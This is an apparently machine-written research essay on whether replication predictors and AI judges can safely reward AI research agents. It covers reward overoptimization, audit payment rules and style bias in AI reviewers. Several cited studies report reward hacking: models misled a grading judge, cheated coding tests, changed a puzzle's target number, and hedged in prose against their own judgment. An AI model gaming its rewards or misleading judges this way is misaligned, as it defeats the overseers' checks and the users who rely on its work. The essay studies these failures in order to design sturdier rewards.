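In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) doubts that any set of conditions can make an automated judge of research safe from gaming. Hullman argues that scientific quality can't be reduced to a few stable signals, and that if any signal is used to allocate attention, authors will put more effort into what it measures and less into tasks it misses, such as developing better theories. This argument is strongest against scores meant to measure overall quality. Replicability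 is narrower, and a real replication can show whether a particular prediction was wrong.

Hullman's other objection is that a claim can replicate reliably without being true, which would be a problem even if the predictor were perfect. Hullman cites simulations in which a false effect replicated often because measurement error was much larger than sampling error. An agent rewarded only for replicability could meet all four conditions and still learn to look for flawed measurements that give the same wrong answer every time.

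## What happened when AI systems were optimised against learned judges

Nobody appears to have trained or prompted a research agent to raise its score from a replication predictor. The closest evidence comes from AI systems optimised against other learned judges, such as automated peer reviewers and models that predict human preferences or citations. In several of these experiments, the judge's score kept rising after real quality had started to fall. Systems trained on predicted research quality appear to do better, but mostly because other AI models evaluated their output.

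Two projects are close in subject, but neither rewards an agent for making claims of its own that would replicate. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Falck, Sabri and colleagues trained an agent to repeat published studies and rewarded it based on an automated judge's grades of its replications. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests whether agents can carry out replications of 39 claims from the social and behavioral sciences.

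### True quality rises, then falls

A reward model is trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised increasingly hard against one. Human labels were too expensive for this, so a large reward model stood in for people. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against a small one and used the large one to measure the true reward.

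They did this in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, while best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases the true reward rose at first and later fell, although the small model's score kept going up. For best-of-n, the curve was:

true reward = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised outputs have moved from the original ones. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. α is how fast the true reward rises at first, and β is how fast the damage builds up. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, picking the best of 6 answers gives a true reward of 0.79, the best of 1,400 gives 1.25, and the best of 60,000 gives 1.16.

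The decline is not inevitable. Gao and colleagues show that if a judge's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, choosing higher-scoring answers would always raise the true reward, though by less than the score suggests. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that a judge that is too generous by the same amount everywhere does no harm, because the damage comes from errors that favor particular behavior. In one case it describes, an edited prompt raised a score for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the expected vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

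More training data made the decline smaller. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times didn't help. The main replication projects supply about 450 outcomes. The threshold doesn't apply directly to replication predictors, which can start from a feature already known to matter, such as the p-value, but it is a reason to be cautious about training a text model on so few labels.

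Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more data would help. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence the developer allows, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to:

√(min(log M, K))

They tested the formula with judges trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted well even when a third of the labels were wrong. That is encouraging for replication labels, which are also noisy. But the ceiling grows very slowly, and going from 450 labels to 45,000 would raise it by only about 30%. The formula also implies that a developer with few labels should optimise lightly. For best-of-n, the number of candidates should be no more than roughly the number of labels.

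The theory behind the formula assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another. A replication predictor that had learned a general rule, such as that larger samples make replication more likely at a given effect size, might learn more from each label than the theory implies. Fresh labels also help, though the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round of retraining reward models on new human feedback slows the decline by less than the one before.

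### An accurate judge can still be a bad reward

Newer experiments replace the reward model with a language model that grades answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a cheap language model to check each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, they also graded answers with a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined to about 28%, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

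The stronger judge's scores fell while the other judge's rose, which strictness alone would not explain, because a stricter judge would give lower scores throughout. Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single shortcut was always rewarded. On scientific questions, this raised the stronger judge's late scores by up to 7 points, but they still fell at least 16 points from their peak. A predictor that outputs a single probability has no separate criteria to drop, although a developer could vary which features it uses.

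In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's accuracy predicts how well it works as a reward. They trained different kinds of judges to imitate a large reference judge, then trained language models against each one. Agreement with the reference judge is measured on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's score during training |
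|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, scores directly | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| The same, with a list of criteria | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 4 billion parameters, reasons first | 85.1 | Rises, then falls |
| 4 billion parameters, reasons first, taught with the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |

Optimising against the judge with the highest agreement led to a decline, and the two small judges produced opposite results despite having nearly the same agreement. Among judges that scored directly, larger ones delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. These experiments support the warning from work on strategic classification and medical surrogates that a replication predictor's AUC on past papers doesn't show whether its score is a safe reward.

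The apparent success in the last row is misleading. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that a trained model was getting its high scores with text that misled the judge instead of doing what users had asked. The same model also beat the comparison model about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark that used a different judge, so a second AI judge is not always an independent check. A real replication is much harder to game, because a paper's wording has no effect on newly collected data.

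The clearest failure was in law, where the questions had known answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that training a model on a reward that stood in for correctness lowered its accuracy on 320 test questions by 43 percentage points. Its answers went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on only 4. They also grew longer and contained more citations and legal phrasing. But the reward was almost uncorrelated with correctness during training, so this was closer to training on noise than to making a good measure unreliable by optimising it. A developer using a typical predictor from the first round of the Predicting Replicability Challenge, where the median AUC was 0.53, would be in a similar position.

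### Systems trained on predicted research quality

The experiment closest to rewarding an agent with a replication predictor used a citation predictor instead. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. They then used the judge to reward a second model for proposing research ideas. The second model wrote several ideas in response to a paper, and each idea's reward was the share of the others it beat in the judge's comparisons.

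The judge generalised well. A version with 4 billion parameters chose correctly in 77% of ordinary test pairs and 81% of pairs published after its training period. It also predicted which conference submissions had higher review scores 79% of the time. When trained only on computer science, it still improved in mathematics and physics. These results suggest that a learned judge of research need not be narrow, though this one had over a thousand times as many labels as a replication predictor would.

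The evidence that the second model's ideas improved is weaker. A majority vote of three other language models favoured the trained model's ideas over the original model's in 76% to 83% of comparisons, depending on model size and test set. Nobody carried out the ideas. Tong and colleagues also trained the larger idea-writing model with a judge not trained on citations, and its ideas still won 73% of comparisons, against 81.5% with the citation-trained judge. Much of the improvement therefore came from matching language models' general preferences, and only the last 8.5 points can be attributed to what the judge learned from citations.

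Other reward models for research vary widely in accuracy. *AlphaResearch* (2025) guides an algorithm-discovery agent with a model trained on peer reviews from ICLR, a machine learning conference. The model classified 72% of new ideas correctly, compared with 65% for human annotators. In *IdeaReward* (2026), general-purpose reward models picked the better-reviewed idea in 48% to 52% of pairs, which is no better than guessing. When one idea came from a person and the other from a language model, the reward models agreed with the annotators in 8% to 41% of cases. This suggests a systematic preference, probably for text written by language models, which would be a serious flaw in a reward for an AI author.

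The best evidence against the worry that AI systems will game a learned judge comes from *AppliedScientist* (2026), in which an agent revised 30 human-written papers using feedback from an AI reviewer. The agent could run new experiments as well as edit the text. The reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best revision of each paper. A second AI reviewer, whose reviews the agent never saw, also scored the revisions higher, and *AppliedScientist* concludes that the papers had really improved.

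That may be true, since running an experiment a reviewer asks for is a sensible way to improve a paper. But choosing each paper's best revision by its score favors revisions that scored well by luck, and the second reviewer provides only weak confirmation. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but at only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. Two AI reviewers can easily agree for reasons a human expert wouldn't share.

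Similar caution applies to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), which found that newer language models write better papers, because the evidence of improvement came from its own automated reviewer. That reviewer is about as consistent with conference decisions as human reviewers are, including on papers published after its training data ends.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) found smaller gains from revision. One AI reviewer's average score for human-written papers rose from 4.99 to 5.29. Those papers were chosen because they had scored below 6, and some low scores are due to chance, so part of the rise could have happened without revision. *LLM-REVal* also suggests that AI reviewers may give lower scores to papers that mainly expose failures or risks. A predictor with the same tendency would discourage an agent from reporting that something didn't work.

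### AI reviewers find errors but barely lower their scores

AI reviewers assess the substance of papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers had access to the papers' code and could search the literature. They raised significant issues more often than each paper's best human reviewer, but more of their points were factually wrong.

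Detecting a problem doesn't necessarily affect the score, though. *PaperAnchor* (2026) planted five wrong numbers in the text of each of 60 papers, where they contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten reviews of the altered papers quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, compared with about one in ten reviews of the clean papers. The errors lowered the average score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Deleting the numbers lowered it slightly less than making them wrong did, and by no more than the usual difference between two reviews of the same paper.

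An agent that kept only revisions with higher scores would have little incentive to correct these numbers. This suggests that giving a replication predictor a study's data and code isn't enough. A developer would also need to plant flaws, such as an undisclosed change of hypothesis, and check that the predicted probability falls by a reasonable amount. A separate program could catch some errors more reliably, for example by recomputing a p-value from the data.

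### Rewording a paper without changing its science

Baumann and colleagues asked language models to rewrite 60 ICLR papers without adding any experiments. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on a 10-point scale, averaged over several prompts, rewriting models and reviewers. As a rough comparison, the *AppliedScientist* revisions, which could include new experiments, gained 1.16 points. The rewritten papers also became more alike.

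Most edits affected only style, but some added interpretations that the results didn't support. Those papers' scores rose even though the science had become slightly worse. Baumann and colleagues also found that AI scores predicted the conference's decisions less accurately than human scores did (AUC 0.71 versus 0.82).

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of particular kinds of wording. They had a model write a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 ICLR papers, told it to preserve each claim's scope and evidence, and gave both versions to six AI reviewers.

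| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

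Every reviewer gave higher scores to confident wording. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL rarely changed a decision, but only because their scores were nearly always high enough for acceptance.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also varied how closely the English resembled a native speaker's, and none of the six reviewers showed a significant preference. This comparison gives an idea of how much of the table is noise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepted only one of the two versions for 16% of papers, but it favored each version about equally often. When one version was worded confidently and the other cautiously, the split decisions overwhelmingly favored the confident version.

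The effect also came more from penalising caution than from rewarding confidence. The cautious versions contained about nine times as many hedging expressions as the originals, and all six reviewers scored them lower. Only two reviewers scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals. An agent that already writes like an ordinary researcher would therefore gain less than the table suggests. But if an agent had learned to describe its doubts candidly, optimising it against a judge like this would train it to stop doing so.

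Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a reasonably good judge by the usual measures. Its scores predicted acceptance of the original papers with an AUC of 0.71 and, after calibration, a Brier score of 0.215. The better replication predictors have similar accuracy, which does not rule out a strong sensitivity to wording.

These reviewers were general-purpose language models that gave an overall opinion and had not been trained on replication outcomes. Rewording a paper would not affect a predictor limited to verified p-values and sample sizes, but it might affect one that reads prose, since Herzenstein and colleagues' coefficients also imply that small changes in wording can move a predicted probability substantially. A developer could run the same test on any replication predictor.

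### AI writing has weakened style as a signal

Text-based predictors depend on how researchers wrote in the past. *Interpretable Research Replication Prediction via Variational Contextual Consistency Sentence Masking* (2022) gives the usual reasoning, which is that practices such as p-hacking and selective reporting leave traces in a paper's text, including its p-values and its description of the procedure. When a language model writes the paper, traces in the content may survive if the model reports what happened, but traces in the style are less likely to survive.

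Ordinary use of AI has already changed one of these signals, without anyone optimising against a predictor. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints and found that complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but that the use of language models had reversed this relationship. Researchers who adopted the models also produced 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background.

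A predictor scores worse when a cue reverses than when it stops working. If a predictor gives claims with some feature a 0.7 probability of replicating and other claims 0.3, its Brier score is 0.29 once the feature stops mattering and half of each group replicates. If the relationship reverses, so that 30% of the first group and 70% of the second replicate, the score is 0.37.

Kusumegi and colleagues didn't study replication, so it is unclear whether the cues that replication predictors use have reversed too. But the SCORE papers all date from 2018 or earlier, before researchers wrote with modern language models, so a predictor trained on them could not have learned the new pattern.

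Losing a stylistic signal can also be an improvement. *Bridging Language Barriers* (Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell, 2025) found that language models had narrowed the gap in vocabulary range between native and non-native English speakers. A predictor that had been using vocabulary as a sign of an author's background would now be less able to do so.

### Does an AI author's prose reveal its judgment?

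Uzzi and Herzenstein's team suggested that human authors' private doubts show in their wording. This would hold for an AI author only if its prose reflected its own assessment. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested something similar for novelty rather than replication.

Zyskind took 40 research questions from accepted conference papers that appeared after the models were trained. Each model answered each question twice, once in ordinary prose, as if advising a researcher, and once with a yes or no on whether anyone had already studied it. In its yes-or-no answers, GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. It usually hedged by saying that earlier work had covered most of the question. All six leading systems had a gap of at least 30 percentage points between the two kinds of answer.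 Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps (the correlation between capability and gap size was 0.81).

How often the models hedged depended heavily on which papers they were given. When Zyskind replaced the most closely related paper with one that only shared the topic, the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. A human reader would take the hedging as doubt about whether the question was new, but the models rated nearly all of the questions as open both before and after the change.

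The prose was still informative. When someone had already studied a question and the relevant paper was available, the models reported this plainly in 88% to 100% of cases. A hedged answer was therefore a fairly good sign that the question was open, though it sounds like the opposite. A predictor trained on one model's writing could learn this pattern, but one trained on human papers would probably make wrong predictions from it. The pattern could also change with the next model.

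Asking the model for its judgment separately worked much better than inferring it from the prose. When Zyskind built answers from GPT-6-Astra's own yes-or-no judgment and its separate checks of the cited papers, the share that plainly described the question as open rose from 8% to 95%. A developer could likewise ask a research agent to state, separately from its paper, the probability that its claim would replicate. It isn't known whether models judge replicability as well as they judged novelty here. The estimate would also become uninformative if the agent were rewarded more for stating a higher number, so the developer would have to reward accuracy, which requires knowing whether some of the claims replicated.

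## Correcting a predicted reward with real replications

A developer can estimate how reliable an agent's claims are by replicating a random sample of them. The developer can also use the results to correct the predicted reward so that the agent's average reward equals the true replication rate of its claims, even if the predictor is useless. However, the corrected reward is noisy, and today's predictors reduce that noise only slightly.

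### The payment rule

Suppose the predictor gives a claim the score f, and the developer audits each claim with probability q. Let y be 1 if the claim replicates and 0 if it doesn't. The agent receives f if there is no audit, and f + (y − f)/q if there is one. Its expected reward is:

(1 − q) × f + q × [f + (y − f)/q] = f + (y − f) = y

The predictor's score cancels out. Audits are rare, so the rule divides the predictor's error by q to make each correction large enough to compensate for the claims that are not audited.

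For example, suppose q is 0.05 and the predictor gives 0.9 to a claim that would fail. The agent receives 0.9 without an audit and 0.9 − 0.9/0.05 = −17.1 with one, so its average reward is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × (−17.1) = 0. If the claim would replicate, the agent receives 2.9 with an audit and its average reward is 1.

Under the audit rule, rewriting a paper no longer raises its reward on average. In the earlier worked example, rewriting raised an average claim's score from 0.50 to 0.85 without changing its 50% chance of replicating. With audits, the expected reward is 0.50 before and after the rewrite. The better method in that example raised the replication rate from 50% to 70% but the average score by less than 0.02. With audits, it raises the expected reward by the full 0.20.

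### A better predictor needs fewer audits

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use the same formula to estimate averages and derive its variance. For one claim and a constant audit probability, it is:

variance of reward = variance of y + Brier score × (1/q − 1)

The first term would remain even if the developer replicated every claim. The second comes from auditing only some of them, and at q = 0.05 it is 19 times the Brier score. The table shows this added variance and the number of audits per 1,000 claims needed to match the added variance of a constant forecast with 50 audits.

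| Predictor | Brier score on the agent's claims | Added variance at q = 0.05 | Audits needed per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on a surface cue that the agent has learned to add | 0.37 | 7.0 | 72 |
| Always answers 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.8 | 50 |
| Pooled Round 2 contest scores, if perfectly calibrated | 0.22 | 4.2 | 44 |
| Meets the Center for Open Science's target | 0.20 | 3.8 | 40 |
| Much better than any current predictor | 0.10 | 1.9 | 21 |

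A predictor as good as the contest's would therefore save about 6 replications in 50 compared with no predictor. A predictor that the agent has learned to fool is worse than none, because it makes the corrections larger and the rewards noisier.

Auditing even 5% of 10,000 claims would take 500 replications, more than all the main replication projects combined.

### The same correction in statistics

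Statisticians use this kind of correction to combine many predictions with a few real measurements. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) start with the average prediction for a large set of cases, then subtract the average error on a smaller set whose true outcomes are known. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 claims with an average score of 0.80. The developer audits 50 of them, which also average 0.80, and 20 replicate. The scores are too high by 0.40 on average, so the estimated replication rate is 40% rather than 80%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points if the scores vary little.

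When every case has the same chance of being labeled, Zrnic and Candès's estimator is identical to the prediction-powered estimator. This estimator is an average over cases, and the audit payment is a single term of that average, given to the agent as a reward.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a rule of thumb that predictions reduce the number of real labels needed by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes. An AUC of 0.66 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, so a typical Round 2 predictor would reduce the number of replications needed by about 8%. SCORE's human experts, with a correlation of about 0.45, would reduce it by about 20%.

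With very few audits, even a somewhat informative predictor can make the estimate worse. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a minimum useful correlation of about 1/√(n/2 − 2) for n labels, assuming normally distributed data. By that rule, a predictor with a correlation of 0.28 needs about 30 audits to improve the estimate. *PPI++* (2023) limits the harm from poor predictions by giving them a weight that can shrink to zero. A developer could do the same by replacing f with a fraction of f throughout the payment rule. The expected reward would still be y, provided the developer chose the fraction beforehand.

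*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applies a similar formula to learning which actions to take. It uses a predicted reward as the baseline and adds a correction wherever a real reward is available. The method is called doubly robust because it is accurate if either the predicted rewards or the estimated probabilities of observing a real reward are right. A developer who runs the audit lottery knows those probabilities exactly, so the method is accurate even when the predicted rewards are wrong.

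### Audits must be unpredictable and sound

If an agent knows which claims the developer will audit, it can do careful work on those and write the rest to get high scores from the predictor. The developer should therefore choose the claims to audit by lottery after the agent has submitted them.

Liu, Gordon and colleagues (*Replication Markets*, 2020) faced a similar problem in SCORE. They expected about 250 replications for 3,000 studies, and worried that traders would concentrate on studies that seemed likely to be chosen. Their solution was to give every study some chance of replication, such as 5%, and divide the payoffs by that chance.

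Giving every claim a chance of being audited is difficult because some studies are nearly impossible to repeat. If the developer can never audit such claims, the agent receives f for them and has a reason to write more of them. The developer could refuse to reward claims that nobody can audit, but the agent would then avoid subjects where studies are hard to repeat.

Zrnic and Candès reduce the number of labels they need by sampling more often where predictions are less certain. This works well for a fixed set of cases but is risky when the agent writing the claims can influence their scores. Suppose the average audit rate is 5% and a typical claim scores 0.6. Under their rule for yes-or-no outcomes, a claim that scores 0.98 has only a 1-in-400 chance of an audit. If the claim is audited and fails, the agent receives a reward of about −391. The expected reward is still correct, but the agent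 could write hundreds of inflated claims before any is audited. A minimum audit rate for every claim would limit this.

The replications also have to be sound, because the rule treats their results as the truth. If a replication has 65% power to detect a real effect, the agent earns 0.65 on average for a true claim. The agent can also earn close to 1 for a false claim if replicators reuse the original study's faulty measure.

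### Training on rare, large corrections

The reward rule is correct only on average, so the training method has to respond to average rewards. If a developer sets a minimum reward of −1 to keep training stable, the false claim in the example with q = 0.05 and f = 0.9 receives 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × (−1), or about 0.81, on average instead of 0.

Common training algorithms also introduce distortions. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that randomly purchased checks give correct updates on average with the simplest reinforcement learning method. It adds that PPO, which limits the size of each update, is biased even when the rewards are exact.

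GRPO, another popular algorithm, scores several answers to the same prompt and often divides the differences between the scores by their spread. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division largely cancels the correction. One very negative reward increases the spread, so its effect is limited however large the penalty. In the paper's example of four cheating answers and four honest failures, training would encourage cheating with a strength of 0.47 without audits and discourage it just as strongly with a full audit. With random audits and the 1/q correction, it would still encourage cheating, with a strength of 0.02.

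They also trained language models on two tasks where a model could fool a basic test but not a stricter one. In the first, a coding task, they audited a random third of the answers that passed the basic test and gave a fixed penalty for each cheat they caught. Late in training, 46% to 56% of answers were still cheats, about as many as with no audits. The penalty was too small for how rarely it applied, so a cheat still earned about 1.5 points on average, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure.

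The second task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model could cheat by changing the target number. Two methods that scaled the correction by the audit probability reduced cheating to about 2% or less, but their models solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than models trained with a less noisy method, which used a fixed penalty and first audited groups of answers in which few had passed the initial test. Auditing everything worked about as well as the less noisy method, so Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the randomness of the corrections and the way the audits were allocated. They audited 28% of passing answers. At 5%, the multiplier on the predictor's error would be 19 instead of 2.6.

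Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) reported a more encouraging result in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Without audits, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to adjust the training updates directly, 95.2% were correct. However, these audits were instant and never wrong, unlike real replications.

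Low audit rates can also work in theory. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, simulated 100 competing laboratories that gained from publishing more papers with less care. Without audits, quality collapsed in nearly every run. Auditing about 2% of papers prevented the collapse in 95% of runs. But most of the benefit came from assuming that audited laboratories, and those closely related to them, would take more care afterwards. Training would have to produce that response in an AI agent.

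### Scoring the design before there are results

Audits work with any predictor, but a developer needs fewer of them if the predictor stays accurate on the agent's papers. One way to protect that accuracy is to score a preregistered design, which is a hypothesis and analysis plan the agent fixes before seeing any data. The agent then can't raise its score by searching for a small p-value or describing a weak result confidently.

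The survey experiments described earlier suggest that designs are informative, since a language model predicted their results well from the study materials. But a replication predictor would have to estimate, without the p-value, how often a positive finding from a given design replicates.

The agent could also depart from its plan. Barnett and colleagues cite a project that found that 58 of 67 clinical trials in leading medical journals reported different outcomes from those in their protocols. A developer can keep the agent to its plan by running the registered analysis automatically and rewarding only the claim that analysis tests. The agent could still earn high scores by polishing the wording of the plan or by proposing studies whose answers everyone already knows.

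### Dropping features that are easy to change

A developer could remove inputs that the agent can change without doing better research, such as wording and paper length. Leaving the text out of Herzenstein and colleagues' model would have lowered its accuracy only a little on random splits of the data, but much more on later papers.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that such removals can backfire. Correcting an AI judge for length improved its rankings when length had nothing to do with quality. On a set of machine-written summaries where people preferred the longer ones, the same correction reduced the judge's success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. The paper recommends checking against a few trusted labels, which audits would supply, before deciding whether to make the correction.

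A test on past papers may overstate the loss, though, because a cue like length could stop being informative once an agent learned to adjust it. The more serious limitation is that a predictor without text relies more on the p-value, so the developer would still need a log of every analysis.

### Retraining on the agent's own claims

Audits label the agent's own papers, which past replication projects can't do. Zrnic and Candès show that a developer can update a predictor as new labels arrive and still get valid estimates, as long as each prediction uses only earlier labels.

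The order of payment and retraining matters because a predictor can memorise its training data. Suppose the developer audits a false claim, retrains on the result, and only then calculates the payment. The predictor now predicts 0 for that claim, so the correction (y − f)/q is also 0 and the large penalty disappears. The agent still receives 0.9 for similar unaudited claims.

A small number of audits can reveal that scores are inflated. If an agent's claims score 0.85 but replicate half the time, about 25 of 50 audited claims will replicate instead of the expected 42 or 43, a gap too large to be chance. Lowering all the scores would correct the average, but the agent would still have an incentive to make the edits that inflated them, since those edits would still raise a claim's score relative to others. To remove that incentive, the predictor has to learn which features the agent is exploiting,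 and 50 labels may be too few for that.

Updating a predictor more often doesn't always improve results, even when nobody is gaming it. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu and Nair (2026) tested a method that updates its predictions and its choice of which cases to label as labels arrive. It outperformed an earlier adaptive method in most settings on eight datasets, but comparisons with simpler approaches, including uniform random sampling, showed that the extra adaptivity sometimes hurt. If the labels came from replications, the agent would also have most of a year between updates to find new cues to exploit.

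### Penalising unfamiliar papers

A developer could also lower the reward for papers unlike those in the predictor's training data. The synthetic market from 2022 gave such papers no score.

A penalty would catch extreme rewriting but miss moderate changes. In the earlier worked example, adding 1.5 units to an average claim's raw score raises its predicted probability from 0.50 to 0.71. About one in thirteen ordinary papers scores at least that high, so the rewritten claim would not look unusual.

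Moya and colleagues prove that if two explanations of which accepted answers are correct fit all of a checker's verdicts equally well, no analysis of those verdicts can tell them apart. A restriction based only on the checker and the agent's behavior therefore can't guarantee fewer errors without also suppressing correct answers. Penalising unfamiliar papers has this weakness, and it would also discourage original research.

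### Reanalysing the raw data

Another option is to have a second AI system reanalyse the agent's data and give the result to the predictor. In *Automated Reproducibility Assessments in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had a language model reanalyse data from 76 published studies. It produced a usable estimate for 69 of them, and for those it reached the original conclusion 96% of the time, compared with 74% for human reanalysts. When the team extended the work to 180 studies, the model's rate fell to 80%. On the studies that people had also reanalysed, the model's rate was 95%, compared with 83% for the human reanalysts.

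These figures measure agreement with the original paper, not accuracy. Every original study had reported support for its claim, so a program that always answered "supported" would agree 100% of the time. The human reanalysts could choose their own methods, and some of their disagreements may have exposed fragile results.

Some evidence suggests that the original authors' results influenced the model. It had access to the whole paper, and its effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but at only 0.11 with the human reanalysts'. Withholding the methods section, or everything but the abstract, made little difference, but the model was always given the claim, stated in the direction the authors had reported.

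Simple copying is an unlikely explanation. The model had to calculate its results with its own code, the team found no sign of copying in its reasoning, and the main results changed little when the team prompted it to be skeptical. The model may instead have used the most obvious analysis, which is often the one the original authors chose. A developer could test for deference by giving the model datasets in which the claim is false, or by hiding the claimed direction of the effect.

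*AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In its experiment, 288 researchers were randomly assigned to 103 teams that tried to reproduce published results. Help from ChatGPT brought no measurable advantage and was associated with finding fewer major errors. Newer models may do better, but a reward needs a check that finds errors, and a high rate of agreement doesn't show that a check does so.

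Even a perfectly honest reanalysis would be weak evidence that a claim will replicate. Suppose 50 of 100 claims would fail to replicate, roughly the rate in SCORE. If reanalysis supports 96 of the 100, at least 46 of those 50 pass. If it supports 80, at least 30 pass. Reanalysis can catch invented statistics and coding errors, but not a fluke in the sample. Repeating the agents' chosen analyses on Gunsilius and colleagues' null datasets would have confirmed every false finding.
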